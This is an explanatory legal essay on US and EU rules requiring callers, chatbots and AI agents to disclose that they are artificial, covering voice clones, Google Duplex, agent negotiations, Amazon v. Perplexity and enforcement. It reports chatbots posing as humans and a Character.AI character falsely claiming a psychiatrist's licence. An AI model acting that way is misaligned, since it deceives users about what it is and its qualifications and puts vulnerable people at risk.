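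The label doesn't replace Ruth's permission. The Commission notes that deployers must also respect laws that give people rights over their own voices, and data protection law if the person is alive. Someone who clones a voice for purely personal purposes, such as a joke on social media, doesn't have to label the clone under the Act, though other laws still apply.

The provider must also mark synthetic audio in a form that software can detect. The Commission lists realistic speech "in a specific person's voice" among the changes substantial enough to require marking. Live calls may be exempt if marking is not technically feasible, the listener knows that the content is AI-generated, and the audio is used immediately and not kept. A shop that records its calls for training could not use this exemption.

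### Four callers

Suppose the shop uses four callers to sell armchairs by telephone. One is an AI system with an invented voice, and another is the same system with a clone of Ruth's voice. The third is Paolo, a salesman in Manila, who speaks for himself while software gives him an American accent. The last is Tom, who works in the shop and lost his speech to a disease. He types what he wants to say, and software speaks it in a copy of his old voice.

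For calls over an ordinary phone line, the table shows who each law requires to tell the customer that the voice or caller is artificial.

| Law | AI, invented voice | AI, Ruth's cloned voice | Paolo, altered accent | Tom, copy of his own voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCPA and FCC rules | No notice of AI, but consent and the caller's identity | The same | Probably nothing under the artificial-voice rule | No notice of AI, but consent and identity on a literal reading |
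| California, section 2874 | Notice if the message is prerecorded | Notice if the message is prerecorded | No | No, since he is not playing a recording |
| California's bot law | No | No | No | No |
| Maine | Notice if a reasonable consumer may think it is human | The same | No | No |
| Utah | If the customer asks | If the customer asks | No | No |
| Article 50, paragraph 1 | Notice, from the supplier | Notice, from the supplier | No | No |
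| Article 50, paragraph 4 | Not on the Act's wording, possibly on the Commission's | Label, from the shop | Unclear | Probably not |

The American laws treat the first two callers the same way. If the clone opens with "I'm an AI system, not a human being", the shop has met its duty in Maine, even if the customer still thinks Ruth lent the machine her voice. Only the deep fake rule treats a copy of Ruth's voice differently from a voice that belongs to nobody.

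#### Paolo's accent

Paolo hears the customer, decides what to answer and says it. By the FCC's reasoning, a voice is artificial because no person is speaking, and Paolo is speaking. But the customer hears a new sound that a model has generated from his voice. The FCC's ruling cites a 2023 federal appeals decision that described an artificial voice as including "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence", and a customer's lawyer could argue that the altered sound originates with the software.

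Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) describes the FCC's refusal to excuse calls with a live agent, which makes the argument for covering Paolo a little stronger. However, the FCC was extending its decision on soundboards, whose operators choose recordings instead of talking. Paolo isn't choosing among clips, and a rule that covered him might also cover an ordinary filter that removes call centre noise. The better reading is that the TCPA's rule on artificial voices doesn't cover him.

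The definition in the FCC's 2024 proposal would have fitted Paolo's case better, since accent software arguably uses machine learning to process speech and produce a voice. He might then have had to disclose at the start of every call that it used AI-generated technology, and many customers would have wrongly concluded that he was a machine.

In Europe, Paolo needs no notice under paragraph 1, because software that helps a human agent communicate does not interact directly with the customer. The deep fake rule is harder to apply. The Commission excludes a radio broadcast in which AI adjusts volume and removes noise "without altering the actual words spoken by speakers or their way of speaking", but an accent is part of a person's way of speaking. The shop could reply that the change is cosmetic, and that the Commission accepts minor adjustments that hardly affect how people judge whether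 content is authentic. That argument would be weaker if the shop chose the accent to make customers think Paolo was calling from nearby.

A notice here would tell the customer where Paolo is, rather than whether he is human. American regulators are considering location disclosure separately. In March 2026 the FCC proposed requiring telephone, cable and similar companies to ensure that staff at their foreign call centres are proficient in American Standard English, and asked whether those companies should disclose when a foreign centre is handling a call. The proposal concerns language and culture, and does not cover furniture shops. A proficiency rule would still give call centres another reason to buy accent software, and disclosing the location would tell customers most of what the software hides.

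If Paolo's software makes him sound like Ruth, European law would require the shop to label the voice as a deep fake, because it resembles a real person who isn't speaking. Paragraph 1 does not apply, since the customer is still talking to a human. Maine and Utah would require nothing, because their laws are about people who mistake a machine for a human.

#### Tom's own voice

A customer who talks to Tom makes neither mistake, because Tom chooses the words and the voice is his. But the TCPA is a bigger problem for Tom than for Paolo, because Tom isn't physically speaking and the sound is plainly synthetic. Read literally, the ruling requires Tom to have consent before calling a mobile phone, even a friend's, and to identify himself at the start of the call.

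In its 2024 proposal, the FCC suggested exempting calls made by people with speech or hearing disabilities who use any technology, AI or not, to communicate by artificial or prerecorded voice. It expected such calls to be few and to go mostly to friends and family who knew to expect them. It also asked whether scammers could abuse the exemption. That worry is reasonable, because a listener cannot check whether the caller has a disability.

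The exemption would not have helped Tom sell armchairs, because it excluded advertisements. He would still have needed customers' written consent to an artificial voice, which a colleague using her natural voice doesn't need. The exclusion protects people from sales callers who falsely claim a disability, but it also makes sales work harder for people who really have one.

Tom's case is simpler. The Commission exempts customised synthetic voices from machine-readable marking when they let people with disabilities communicate and only transform "authentic human input", because the meaning does not change. The same software would have to mark its output if the shop used it to make a machine speak as Ruth. A supplier that sells one voice-cloning product for both purposes therefore needs to know how each customer is using it. Tom's speech is probably not a deep fake either, because it is what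 it appears to be, Tom telling a customer about a chair.

The exemption depends on Tom supplying the meaning. Typing is slow, so software can help by turning two words into a full sentence. If Tom types "beech, sturdy" and the software adds that the chair has a ten-year guarantee, it has done more than transform his input. The Commission's reason for exempting his voice doesn't cover that sentence, even though the customer hears it in Tom's voice.

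## AI agents that contact people on someone's behalf

In May 2018 Google demonstrated Duplex, software that phones businesses on a customer's behalf, whereas Anna talks to customers on behalf of a furniture shop. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, played recordings of Duplex calling a hair salon and a restaurant. Fortune (2018) reported that the people who answered apparently had no idea they were talking to a machine, and that the software said "ummm" and "aaah" as a person might. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci accused Google of adding these sounds to deceive them.

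Google said it had built Duplex to sound natural so that people would find the conversation comfortable, and that it would experiment with the right way to be transparent. After the outcry it promised to build in disclosure, and in June *Google prepping its Duplex bot for a summer rollout* (Nakashima, 2018) reported that the software would identify itself as an automated assistant at the start of each call. But in one of the first real calls, that autumn, Duplex did not say it was a machine. Slashdot's *Google Is Being Vague With Disclosure In Early Real-World Duplex Calls* quotes its opening words, "Hi, I'm calling to make a reservation for a client." Duplex added that it was calling from Google and might record the call.

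Duplex was an early AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions. Its principal, the person it acted for, was the diner who wanted the table. The restaurant learned that the caller was acting for someone, but not who that person was or that the caller was software. A person contacted by an agent may want to know both who its principal is and that it is software.

Google had to train Duplex extensively for each kind of call, and it could not hold a general conversation. Today's agents do much more. Steptoe's *AI Agents*, a law firm's guide, describes systems that work out for themselves how to reach a goal, and that send messages, update records and start transactions, often with little human intervention. The European Commission mentions agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. For example, an agent could email five furniture shops, haggle over the price of a beech armchair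 and buy it from the cheapest shop.

### Laws written for the opposite case

Suppose Leila's agent emails a furniture shop to ask whether an armchair will fit through a narrow door. Maria, who works there, spends 20 minutes measuring it and writes a friendly reply to someone she thinks is Leila. Maine's chatbot law doesn't protect Maria, because it covers consumers and she is at work. Utah's rule applies to suppliers, and Leila isn't one. California's AB 1609 covers only the customer service chatbots of large businesses.

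California's bot law is different because it binds anyone who uses a bot, including a customer. But Leila's agent asked an honest question, so it didn't deceive anyone about the content of its message. If it had posed as Leila and invented a rival shop's $300 offer to get a lower price, it would have come closer to breaking the law. Even then, the law covers only bots used "online," which probably excludes ordinary email.

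The federal rule on artificial voices also applies to calls made for customers. If Leila's agent calls a hairdresser's mobile in a synthetic voice, it needs the hairdresser's prior consent. The hairdresser may have given that consent by advertising the number for bookings. The rule does not require the agent to disclose that it is a machine.

Agents can take up a lot of a business's time, which weakens one possible defense of the older laws, that a receptionist loses little by being polite to software because she isn't deciding whether to trust a sales claim. Suppose 40 people each want a haircut, and each person's agent calls the same five salons to compare prices. Each salon gets 40 calls and, on average, eight bookings. At two minutes a call, that is 80 minutes on the phone for eight customers, and few people would have made all those calls themselves. A salon that knew which calls came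 from machines could send them to its website.

The older laws were also written for one bot talking to one person. Leila's agent may instead ask a booking service's agent for a table. That agent then asks the restaurant's agent, which puts a note on the waiter's screen. Only the restaurant's agent communicates directly with the waiter, although Leila's agent started the exchange.

### What the Commission expects of agents

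Under paragraph 31 of the Commission guidelines, Article 50(1) covers AI agents that can interact with the people who instruct them or with anyone else they meet while carrying out a task. Those other people include company representatives, such as receptionists. An agent must disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting.

A provider often can't know in advance whether its agent will deal with a person or a machine. The same software might send one order to a warehouse's computer and another to a carpenter. The Commission therefore wants providers to design agents, "at the architecture level", to disclose that they are AI wherever they are reasonably likely to interact with a human. Relying on the agent to notice when a human has joined would be risky, since people can't reliably tell humans from machines either.

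The rule became stricter during drafting. The European Commission's May draft (2026) covered an agent if its provider had designed it to interact with people, whereas the final text covers any agent capable of doing so. An agent sold for tidying up files is therefore covered if it can also send emails. The draft did not mention the principal.

Lawyers describe the threshold differently. DLA Piper (2026) writes that an agent should disclose itself wherever interaction with a person is "possible", which is much broader than "reasonably likely". For example, if an agent sends an order to a warehouse's computer, contact with a person is possible because an engineer might later read the log, but it isn't likely.

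The guidelines exclude calls between machines "whose outputs are not intended to reach" a natural person. When Anna's software queries a courier's agent to find out where a sofa is, neither system has to notify the other. But the answer is meant for the customer, and paragraph 31 also covers agents that work behind the ones dealing with people. Together, these passages could mean that the courier's agent must disclose itself, although it has no way to address the customer. The more sensible reading, which the guidelines don't spell out, is that Anna gives the notice and the courier's agent must supply her with any information she needs to pass on.

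The Commission also expects an agent to disclose itself to its own user at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back, and when it relies on another AI system's output. Its concern is control. Somebody who approves a payment should be aware that she is approving a machine's proposal, perhaps based on another machine's output. The Commission therefore expects disclosure even to Leila, who knows that she is using an agent, although the obviousness exception might seem to remove the need.

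### Does the AI Act require an agent to name its principal?

Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's page, requires providers to ensure that people know "they are interacting with an AI system". It doesn't mention the person the system is acting for.

In a 2026 Conventus Law article on the draft guidelines, Oliver Belitz of the law firm Bird & Bird notes that the Act never uses the word "agent", and that the Commission considered introducing agent concepts through the Digital Omnibus but chose not to. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) adds that the draft technical standards don't use the term as a legal category either. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act* explains that an agent will typically be an AI system, so the rules for AI systems apply to it. The same page calls the Commission's thinking on agents "only preliminary".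 The Act therefore provides a firm basis for requiring disclosure that an agent is a machine, but a much weaker one for requiring disclosure of whom it acts for.

The Commission justifies it by saying that people need to know where a message comes from, who delegated the authority and who is accountable for the consequences. The Commission could also rely on the purpose of paragraph 1, because a landlord can't judge how much to trust an offer from "an AI system" without knowing whether anyone backs it.

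The obviousness exception is evidence against the Commission's reading. If the notice had to name the principal, an agent with an obviously robotic voice would not have to say who sent it, even though the person answering would need to know just as much. The exception makes sense for disclosing that the caller is a machine but not for disclosing who sent it, which suggests that the legislature meant the notice to cover only the first.

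The duty would also be stricter for software than for people. A human bidder at an auction may act for a collector who wants to stay anonymous. A woman leaving a violent partner can have a friend ask about a flat without giving her name, but under paragraph 31 her AI agent would have to disclose whom it was acting for. The guidelines make no exception for cases like hers, and they don't address whether the agent could say only that it was acting for "a client". That probably wouldn't be enough, since the Commission's reason for the duty is accountability.

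A provider fined only for not naming the agent's principal would have a good chance of winning in court, because the guidelines are not binding and the text of the law supports the provider. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, lists agents among the systems covered but doesn't mention principals in its summary of the duties. Most providers will probably comply anyway, since "I am an AI system writing for Leila Haddad" is only a few words longer than the notice they must already give.

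### Two agents and a landlord

Suppose Leila is looking for a flat in Lisbon. At 9 p.m. on Monday her agent emails Owen, who lets three flats there, to ask whether he would take €880 a month instead of €920. Owen's agent replies within a minute and suggests €900. Leila's agent accepts, subject to a viewing. By 9.05 the thread has five emails, and no human has read any of them. Owen reads them at 8 a.m. on Tuesday.

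The exclusion for exchanges between machines doesn't apply to Monday night's exchange, because both agents wrote ordinary emails for people to read. The provider of Leila's agent therefore owes Owen notice that he is dealing with an AI system and, if the Commission is right about principals, that the system acts for Leila. The provider of Owen's agent owes Leila the equivalent notice.

Notice is due by each person's first interaction with the system. The better view is that Owen interacts with it when he reads the email on Tuesday, because Leila's agent would answer if he replied, though one could object that reading isn't interacting. In practice the timing makes little difference, because software cannot add a notice to an email it has already sent, so the notice must be there from the start.

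The disclosure should also be at the top of every email. Many email programs show the newest message first, so Owen may begin with the fifth email and never scroll down to the first.

Owen might not open the thread. If his own agent tells him "Leila has agreed to €900 and would like a viewing", he won't see the label on her agent's emails and could easily think that she typed them. The guidelines expect his agent to disclose that it is an AI when it relies on another AI system's output, but read literally, they don't require it to disclose that Leila's emails also came from a machine. A well-designed agent would pass the label on.

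Neither Leila nor Owen owes anybody a notice under paragraph 1, which binds only providers. Leila isn't a deployer, because looking for a home is a purely personal activity. Owen probably is one, since the Commission treats any activity that brings a regular economic benefit as professional, but that gives him no duty here. So if Leila tells her agent to sign as her and leave out the label, she doesn't break the AI Act. If the agent obeys, its provider may have broken the Act by building a system that lets users switch the notice off. If Leila read and sent each email herself, Owen would be dealing with her, and nobody would owe him a notice.

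If Leila builds her own agent from free, open-source parts, she might count as the provider and owe Owen the notice herself, which would be an odd result. The suppliers of those parts have no duty under Article 50, and the exclusion for personal use covers only deployers' obligations. A regulator seems very unlikely to pursue her.

The agent's provider might also be outside the Union. For example, Leila might live in Boston and use an agent sold only in the United States to email a landlord in Lisbon. The Act covers foreign providers whose output people use in the Union, but the Commission says incidental or unforeseeable use shouldn't be enough by itself to bring a provider under the Act. A provider whose product can email any address in the world may find it hard to argue that an email to Lisbon was unforeseeable.

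If the flat were in Fresno, California's bot law would require nothing from either side, because both agents told the truth and used email instead of a public website. Leila's agent might not even be a bot under that law, because it writes from her own account, where she may type many of the messages herself. If the agents had exchanged messages on a listings site, the exchange would have counted as online, but Owen's agent could still have pretended to be Owen as long as it didn't do so in order to lie about the flat. It is also doubtful whether renting a home meets the law's requirement of a "purchase or sale of goods or services".

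In Portland, Maine, the reasonable-consumer test probably applies to Owen's agent because he lets flats as a business. His lawyer could argue that on Monday night his agent dealt only with Leila's agent, which can't be misled. But if Leila later reads "Happy to show you round, Owen", she may well believe that he wrote it, so he should have put a notice in the email. Owen could be misled about Leila in the same way, but Maine law wouldn't protect him.

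| Law | Notice to Owen about Leila's agent | Notice to Leila about Owen's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50, paragraph 1 | Yes, from its provider, in the emails themselves | Yes, from its provider, in the emails themselves |
| California's bot law | No | No |
| Maine | No, he is not the consumer | Probably, from Owen |

### Proving whose agent it is

Anyone can write "I am an AI system acting for Leila Haddad". Owen has little reason to doubt that the sender is an AI, since few people gain anything by pretending to be software. But a fraudster could falsely claim to act for Leila and have an agent ask Owen to return her deposit to a new bank account. Naming her as the principal would make the fraud more convincing.

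The Commission suggests that agents disclose their identity in a verifiable way "to the extent feasible". A footnote refers to electronic attestations of attributes, which are digital statements, with an origin that others can check, about a person or thing. EU law on electronic identification lets people keep such attestations in an EU Digital Identity Wallet, and the Commission has proposed a similar wallet for businesses. It says the wallets can hold attestations of an agent's identity, attributes and authorisations.

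For Leila, this could work in three steps:

1. Leila uses her wallet to authorise her agent to negotiate a lease in her name, up to €900 a month.
2. The agent attaches the attestation to its emails.
3. Owen's software checks that the attestation is genuine, that it covers this agent and that €900 is within the limit.

Owen would then know more than most landlords do about a human who claims to be writing for a friend. But if only software can read the credential, Owen learns nothing from it until his software puts it into words, so it can't replace the notice. It also proves only that Leila authorized the agent, not that the agent understood her or will keep its promise about the viewing. And if few honest agents carry credentials, Owen can't infer much from a missing one.

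Credentials might help the woman who doesn't want to give her name. In principle, a credential could confirm, without identifying her, that the agent acts for a real adult whose income covers the rent. That would address much of a landlord's legitimate concern at the enquiry stage, but it would not satisfy paragraph 31 as written.

### Must an agent identify itself to a website?

Agents also use websites without contacting anyone. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there at the user's direction. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorise Perplexity's AI products to interact with its store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string" (text that identifies a program to a website) that would have let Amazon recognise and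 block the assistant.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian statute. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) describes the accusation as failing to disclose when Comet was shopping for a real person. On 9 March 2026 a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought customers' permission for the assistant to use their accounts made no difference, because Amazon had not given its own permission. The appeals court put the order on hold before it took effect.

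On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, set the injunction aside. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win under the federal act because the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", as quoted in Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), this was the first time a federal appeals court had considered how these laws apply to AI agents.

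Amazon asked the court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling had weakened website owners' ability to set the terms on which "potentially destructive AI agents" enter their systems (MediaPost, *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), so Comet can keep shopping on Amazon.

The decision concerns an early order under computer access laws. It doesn't give agents a right to hide from websites or settle whether Perplexity had to follow Amazon's terms of service. Amazon has a fair point that a site can't guard against a badly behaved agent it can't recognise. But a site that can recognise agents can also shut out the good ones, and Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". Agent companies have more reason to hide from websites than from receptionists,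 because a website that recognises agents can refuse them all at once, while a receptionist who learns she is talking to software is deciding how to treat one call.

Bot disclosure laws barely apply to this dispute. Article 50 of the EU AI Act protects natural persons, and no person reads an agent's request for a product page. California's bot law defines "person" to include corporations, so a Californian retailer could in theory count as the person a bot misleads. But an agent making a genuine purchase isn't deceiving the retailer about anything the statute covers.

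Whether an agent must disclose that it is an AI system can change within a single shopping trip. Suppose Leila's agent buys a lamp from a European website. Article 50 doesn't require the agent to identify itself during the purchase. The lamp doesn't arrive, so the agent opens the site's help chat and an employee answers. The agent must now tell the employee, in its first message, that it is an AI system.

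## How the laws have been enforced

Suppose Anna, the furniture shop's chatbot, tells a customer in Fresno that she is a mother of two and has the same armchair at home. The shop gives no notice that Anna is a bot, and the customer buys the chair. If software runs nearly all of Anna's account and the shop meant to deceive people, the shop has probably broken California's bot law. But that law doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. Newer laws do both, though few have been in force for long. Authorities that have acted against chatbot companies have mostly used older laws on consumer protection, medical licences and telephone calls.

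### Who can act, and what it could cost

| Law | Who can act | What they must prove about the notice | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's bot law, through the state's Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general, district attorneys, some city and county lawyers, and customers who lost money | No notice, plus intent to deceive about identity and content for a sale or vote | $2,500 per violation to the state, or the customer's money back |
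| Maine | Attorney general, and probably customers who lost money | No clear notice where a reasonable consumer may think the chatbot is human | $10,000 per intentional violation |
| Utah | Division of Consumer Protection | A clear request that the business did not answer truthfully | $2,500 per violation, or $5,000 for breaching an order |
| New York's companion law | Attorney general | A missing notice at the start or every three hours | $15,000 a day |
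| California's companion law | Users whom a violation has harmed | No notice where a reasonable person would be misled | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees |
| Article 50, paragraph 1 | National authorities, and the Commission's AI Office for some systems | No notice, unless the provider shows that the machine was obvious | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

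The law firm Cooley notes that California's bot law has no enforcement mechanism of its own. The attorney general and customers can instead sue under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which treats a breach of almost any other statute as an unlawful business practice. Perkins Coie, another law firm, puts the fine at up to $2,500 per violation when the attorney general sues. If a court counted each deceived customer as one violation, a shop that deceived 40 people could owe $100,000. Customers who sue can recover only what the practice cost them, so someone deceived into buying a $400 armchair could get back at most $400.

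A private person probably can't sue under California's bot law itself. In an article for ABTL, Schwartz compared the law with a Labor Code section that the California Supreme Court considered in *Lu v. Hawaiian Gardens Casino* (2010). The court found nothing in the section's wording to show that the legislature wanted private people to be able to sue, and it took the fact that the legislature's own analysts never mentioned such suits as strong evidence that it didn't. Schwartz found that the bot law's legislative history didn't mention them either. The only hint about enforcement was an Assembly committee's estimate that investigating and prosecuting violations would cost the state's Department of Justice tens of thousands of dollars, which he took to mean less than one full-time lawyer a year.

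Schwartz also argued that anyone with a good claim under the bot law would usually have one for fraud, since she would only have to show in addition that she had justifiably relied on the lie. He wondered whether the law would amount to more than "a cumulative obligation not to defraud". Unlike fraud, the law can be broken by using a bot that fools nobody, but prosecutors seem unlikely to spend money on such cases. Voters are in a weaker position than customers, because someone whom a bot misled about a candidate has probably lost no money and would struggle to show that she relied on the bot. The election half of the law therefore depends almost entirely on public prosecutors.

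In Maine, a breach of the chatbot law is also a breach of the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act. The attorney general can ask a court to stop the practice whether or not the violation was intentional, but can seek a penalty only if it was. Customers can sue under the same act only if they have lost money or property. A customer who thought Anna was human but received exactly the beech armchair she paid for has probably lost neither.

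Utah's Division of Consumer Protection can impose fines without going to court first. A saved chat transcript would normally show whether the customer asked if they were talking to a machine and what the software answered, but after a phone call the only evidence may be the customer's memory.

The companion laws increase what companies could owe, in different ways. In New York, an app that ran for 30 days without its notices could owe $450,000, however many people used it. Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025) explains that in California, users harmed by a violation can seek at least $1,000 per violation plus attorney's fees. Attorney's fees matter because few lawyers would take a case worth $400 to one customer.

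Article 99 of the AI Act caps fines for breaking the disclosure rules at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. If Anna's supplier is a small company with a turnover of €4 million, it risks at most €120,000, while a group with a turnover of €2 billion risks up to €60 million. Anyone with grounds to think that a provider has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, even if they were never a customer. The authority must take the complaint into account, but the Act doesn't entitle them to a decision or compensation. Consumer organisations can also bring collective actions, because Article 110 adds the Act to the EU directive on such actions.

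The AI Office generally supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, so it would normally supervise OpenAI's ChatGPT. If Anna's supplier used another company's model, a national authority would supervise Anna.

### Looking for a case under California's bot law

Six web searches and one news search found no case brought under California's bot law since it became operative in July 2019. The searches did not cover court dockets, and they could easily have missed a complaint with no press coverage, a lawsuit that cites the law among a dozen others, or a warning letter that persuaded a company to add a notice.

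*Undisclosed AI Chatbot Lawsuits*, a page the Lyon Firm's lawyers use to look for clients, calls the law the BOTS Act. That is also the usual name of a federal law against software that buys up event tickets, so a search for "BOTS Act enforcement" finds cases about concert tickets. The FTC first enforced the federal law in 2021, against three ticket brokers.

Commentary on the bot law doesn't mention a case either. Before the law took effect, AdExchanger's *California's Anti-Bot Law Raises the Stakes for the Use of AI Influencers* reported that many people regarded it as a policy statement and expected the attorney general to have more pressing work. Five years after it took effect, *California's Bolstering Online Transparency Act targets bot disclosures in elections and transactions* (Rubin, Sampson and Van Eecke, 2024) described the law without citing any enforcement. The California Senate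 Judiciary Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), which analyses a bill to strengthen the law, cites no case under it. All three are short and had other things to cover, so they could have left out a case. But the law was the first of its kind in the country, and law firms would probably have publicised the first prosecution widely.

Authorities pursued Devumi, a seller of fake followers whose customers helped make the case for California's 2018 law, under general laws that already treated selling fake popularity as deceptive. New York's attorney general settled with the company in January 2019, before California's law became operative. That October the FTC announced a settlement with Devumi's chief executive, who accepted a $2.5 million judgment and had to pay $250,000 of it.

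### The bill that would have added a penalty

AB 410 had no enforcement clause when it reached the Assembly's privacy committee in the spring of 2025. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025), Lori Wilson, who introduced the bill, accepted amendments that would let the attorney general, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys and city prosecutors sue for an injunction and $1,000 per violation. Customers could not sue under the bill.

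The new penalty was smaller than the $2,500 already available under the Unfair Competition Law, but prosecutors would no longer have had to prove intent. They could presumably have asked for the larger sum too, because the bot law adds to other laws instead of replacing them.

LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) shows that the bill passed the privacy committee by 12 votes to 1 on 1 April, the Assembly by 77 to 2 on 3 June, and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 13 to 0 on 15 July. Microsoft supported it. Oakland Privacy had opposed an earlier version, but by July the Senate committee had received no timely opposition.

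On 18 August the Senate Appropriations Committee placed AB 410 on its suspense file, a list of bills that would cost the state more than a set amount, and on 29 August it held the bill there. The reason is unclear, because California's appropriations committees deal with hundreds of such bills in a single hearing and don't have to explain their choices.

Cost may discourage enforcement. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 410 (Wilson)* (2025) warned of "unknown, potentially significant" costs to the courts and estimated that an eight-hour court day costs about $10,500. It would take 11 penalties of $1,000 each to cover one such day. The Department of Justice expected no significant effect on its work, but said it might need more money if several such bills passed together.

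Yet California's companion chatbot bill, SB 243, became law that October, and it lets users sue, which could bring the courts more cases than AB 410 would have. Cost alone therefore doesn't explain why only SB 243 passed. SB 243 aimed to protect children after widely reported deaths, which may have made it harder to stop.

### Cases against chatbot companies

State attorneys general have nonetheless taken action on chatbots using long-standing consumer protection, licensing, privacy and advertising laws, according to PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026).

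Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, has attracted the most attention. Several states began investigating it after a 2024 lawsuit over a child's suicide. *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), from the Illinois Attorney General's Office, reports that these states found potential consumer protection and privacy violations. In August 2025, the Texas attorney general opened an investigation into whether Character.AI and Meta had misleadingly marketed chatbots as mental health tools. Kentucky sued Character.AI under its consumer protection law in January 2026.

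Pennsylvania's suit is the closest to the subject of bot disclosure laws, because it concerns a chatbot that misrepresented what it was. The facts come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), filed on 1 May. An investigator opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and chose a character called Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He said he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie raised the possibility of depression and offered to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication would help, the character replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It said it held a Pennsylvania licence and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April.

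Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act, which bans practising medicine without a licence and lets the state ask a court to stop unlawful practice without showing that anyone was hurt. California's bot law would have been much less useful. Emilie is an automated account, but a prosecutor would have to show that the company meant people to mistake the character for a human, which would be difficult on a site people visit to talk to AI characters. A notice saying "Emilie is an AI" wouldn't have resolved Pennsylvania's complaint, because users still wouldn't have known that the licence was invented. Character.AI can argue that everyone understands the characters as fiction, and a court may find it hard to say when a story about a doctor becomes medical practice.

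The problem behind Pennsylvania's complaint extends beyond one character. White (2026), in *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose*, reported that the news organisation Spotlight PA had tested ten popular companion and role-playing chatbots. Those on five sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) gave a false Pennsylvania medical licence number. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not claim to be licensed under the same circumstances. The results depended partly on prompting, though. The Replika character at first recommended seeing a healthcare provider, and gave a number only after the reporter told the character it was a doctor.

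Penalties may have little effect on Character.AI, because its owner, Character Technologies, is in bankruptcy. US bankruptcy law generally lets states continue cases that protect the public but stops them from collecting money outside the bankruptcy process. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the proceedings in October 2026. The California Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) that in November, 42 attorneys general opposed a plan to auction the platform on 1 December along with the private chats of more than 21 million US accounts. Minors held more than 2.1 million of those accounts.

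Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, thinks the suit is likely to serve as a playbook for other plaintiffs and to show legislators what they might ban. Several more states sued in October 2026, accusing ChatGPT of harming children and deceiving adults, according to the International Business Times' *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits From Multiple States Over Claims ChatGPT Harms Children* (2026). *Attorney General Mayes Announces Lawsuit against OpenAI for Deceiving Arizonans*, from the Arizona Attorney General's Office, concerns what people were led to believe about ChatGPT's safety. Hardly anyone who uses ChatGPT thinks a person is typing the answers, so a disclosure law would add little to these cases.

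Utah has its own disclosure rule but has also used general law. In June 2025 it sued Snap, the company behind Snapchat, under its consumer protection and privacy statutes, partly over the My AI chatbot. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots and what they tell users and parents. The orders were for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

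General consumer law could in principle cover Anna's silence too. Cooley's *AI Chatbots at the Crossroads* (2025) warns that attorneys general may treat an undisclosed bot as an unfair or deceptive practice even where no statute requires disclosure, though the firm doubts such claims have much merit. It also notes that New Jersey has a law similar to California's against using undisclosed bots to deceive online customers.

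Private plaintiffs have sued under California's wiretapping law, which allows $5,000 per violation without proof of financial loss. The bot law offers a caller nothing and doesn't cover ordinary phone calls. Eliza Taylor sued ConverseNow under the wiretapping law, alleging that it intercepted and recorded her call to a Domino's restaurant that used the company's AI phone assistant. In August 2025 a federal court refused to dismiss the case, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *U.S. Federal Court Allows CIPA Class Action Against AI Customer Service Provider* (2025). The ruling only lets the case continue. Telling Taylor at the start of the call that the assistant was an AI would not by itself have given ConverseNow permission to record her.

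### The calls in Biden's voice

The two best-known penalties involving a cloned voice came from the FCC, and neither was for failing to disclose AI. On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call that sounded like Joe Biden urging them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted arranging the calls.

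In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which bans transmitting misleading caller information to defraud, cause harm or wrongfully obtain something of value. The calls had appeared to come from the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party. Lingo Telecom, the company that put the calls onto the phone network, had agreed in August to pay $1 million. It had not properly checked the caller's right to use the number before vouching for it.

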